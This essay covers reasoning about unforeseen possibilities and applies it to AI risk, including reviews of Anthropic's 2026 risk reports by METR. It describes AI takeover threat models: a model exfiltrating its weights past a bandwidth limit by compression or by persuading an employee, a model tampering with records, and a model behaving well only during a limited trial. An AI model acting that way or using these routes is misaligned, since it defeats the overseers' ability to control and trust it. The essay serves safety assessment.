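In standard decision theory, a person starts with a complete list of what might happen, gives each possibility a probability and a value, and picks the action with the best average result. Someone who knows that their list is incomplete can't quite do this, a problem that economists and philosophers call unawareness.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when a new possibility turns up. The old probabilities should all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. If a security team thinks a break-in came through email (50%), a stolen password (30%) or a supplier (20%), and then learns of a fourth route that it considers 10% likely, the first three should become 45%, 27% and 18%.

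The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones should seem relative to each other. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner going into a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests the two may be planning a surprise party. The affair should become less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, because the party explains the secrecy just as well. Similarly, engineers who think an AI has tampered with its records should become less suspicious if they learn of a bug that would produce the same strange entries. Karni and Vierø's rule is convenient when the new possibility has no bearing on the evidence for the old ones, but it doesn't hold in general.

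In later work, Karni and Vierø consider people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe. If such a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, they act as if they had assigned a probability to a surprise and a value to whatever the surprise turns out to be.

A small example shows how much this does and doesn't settle. Suppose that releasing an AI system will bring a benefit of 10 units if nothing unforeseen happens, and a loss of 1,000 units if something does. With a probability *r* of a surprise, the release is worthwhile on average only if

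10 × (1 − *r*) > 1,000 × *r*

which means that *r* must be below about 1%. Someone who puts the chance of a surprise at 0.5% should release the system, and someone who puts it at 2% should not. Both are perfectly consistent, and the theory doesn't say which of them is right. They might also disagree about the 1,000, because nobody can say how bad an unimagined event would be, and some surprises are pleasant.

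The theory at least makes people write down a number for the remainder, which others can then question. People who expect to learn of new possibilities also have a reason to prefer actions they can undo. If a company releases a system to only a few hundred users, it can respond to a surprise that would have been too late to fix after a release to everyone. This helps less if the AI can recognize a limited trial and behave well until it ends.

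### Making better lists

People can also shrink the unlisted remainder before they estimate it. They should write their lists separately and merge them before any discussion, since separate lists covered more than discussion did in Gettys's experiments. The overlap between the lists then gives a rough check on how complete the merged list is. If six experts name 60 routes to disaster, counting repeats, and 30 of those were named by only one expert, then about half of what a seventh similar expert named would be new, and the group should keep adding to the list.

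The group should list defenses and obstacles in the same way, since takeover stories often leave them out. It could then show half its members the list of routes and ask for the chance of a takeover, and show the other half the list of obstacles and ask for the chance of no takeover. If the first half say 30% and the second half say 90%, the answers add up to 120%. The second answer implies a 10% chance of takeover, so the group's estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 30% depending on how someone asks the question. Averaging the two estimates would be reasonable, but the true chance may lie outside that range.

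Ord and colleagues recommend splitting the experts into a blue team, which tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that there is a danger. The teams then take turns criticizing each other's work. This should help with gaps caused by wishful thinking, though both teams may have the same blind spots.

A company can also record how often its security incidents come by a route that was not on its list. If 8 of the last 20 did, the listed routes account for only 60% of incidents, so an estimate of 3% for the listed routes should become 3%/0.6, or 5%, for all routes together. Like the count of kinds seen once, this method assumes that future sources of trouble will resemble past ones.

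### Limits that apply to every route

A limit from physics or resources can apply even to routes that nobody has listed. The physicists who relied on cosmic rays did not have to list every way a collision might destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions without destroying it.

Something similar is possible with AI systems. To copy itself out of its developer's computers, an AI model would have to send out its weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of. If the weights take up two terabytes, and the hardware lets only two gigabytes a day leave the building, a full copy takes 1,000 days. It doesn't matter how cleverly the model hides the data or which program it takes over, because all the data has to pass through the same connection.

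Such a limit works only if its assumptions hold. The model might compress the weights, or persuade an employee to carry out a hard drive. It might also do harm from inside the company without copying itself, which the limit was never meant to prevent. People may also be wrong about what the connection is, as the testers learned in the summer of 2026 when the network they thought was simulated turned out to be the internet.

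People checking a limit still have to list the ways around it, but this is much easier than listing every plan a superhuman planner might think of. They need to find every cable into one building and every person who can enter it, which is a short list that they can check by looking.

### Safety from limited ability

Anthropic's safety reports rely partly on a similar limit, in this case on what its models can do. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined the most obvious routes to sabotage one by one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but it also assesses particular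 routes and claims that the company's "threat modeling", or study of how things could go wrong, is sufficient.

The argument "we have listed every route and blocked each one" is wrong if there is even one more route. But the argument "every serious route takes weeks of skilled, undetected work, and this model can't do that" can be right even if there are thousands of unlisted routes, as long as they all take that kind of work.

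In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, or AI systems having goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited ability rather than because of the company's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

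Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This doubt is serious because a check provides no evidence if its result would be the same with or without danger. Suppose a company's checks would give reassuring results 95% of the time if its models were safe and 90% of the time if they were dangerous. A reassuring result should then multiply the odds of safety by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly lightweight review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

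The argument from limited ability has weaknesses too. The first is that it can also depend on a short list, because people decide which abilities a takeover would require by thinking about the takeovers they can imagine. If there is an easier route that nobody has thought of, a model might be able to follow it while failing every test of the abilities that seemed necessary.

Measuring what a model can do is also difficult. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend in earlier models, a small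 amount of information from Anthropic, and an open-ended research task on which the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusions before while criticizing its evidence. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found in May that the staff survey behind this argument was too small and vague to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The second reason relies on what people haven't seen, but it is fairly good evidence because many people were using the model and had good reason to report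 such a case.

The argument also goes out of date. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become far more capable.

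Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would like outside investigators to spend less time checking those claims and more time producing new evidence, published in enough detail for other scientists to draw their own conclusions. Such evidence will matter more once a model can do weeks of skilled work without anyone noticing. Anyone arguing that the model is safe will then have to rely on its safeguards and its goals, the parts of Anthropic's case that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.
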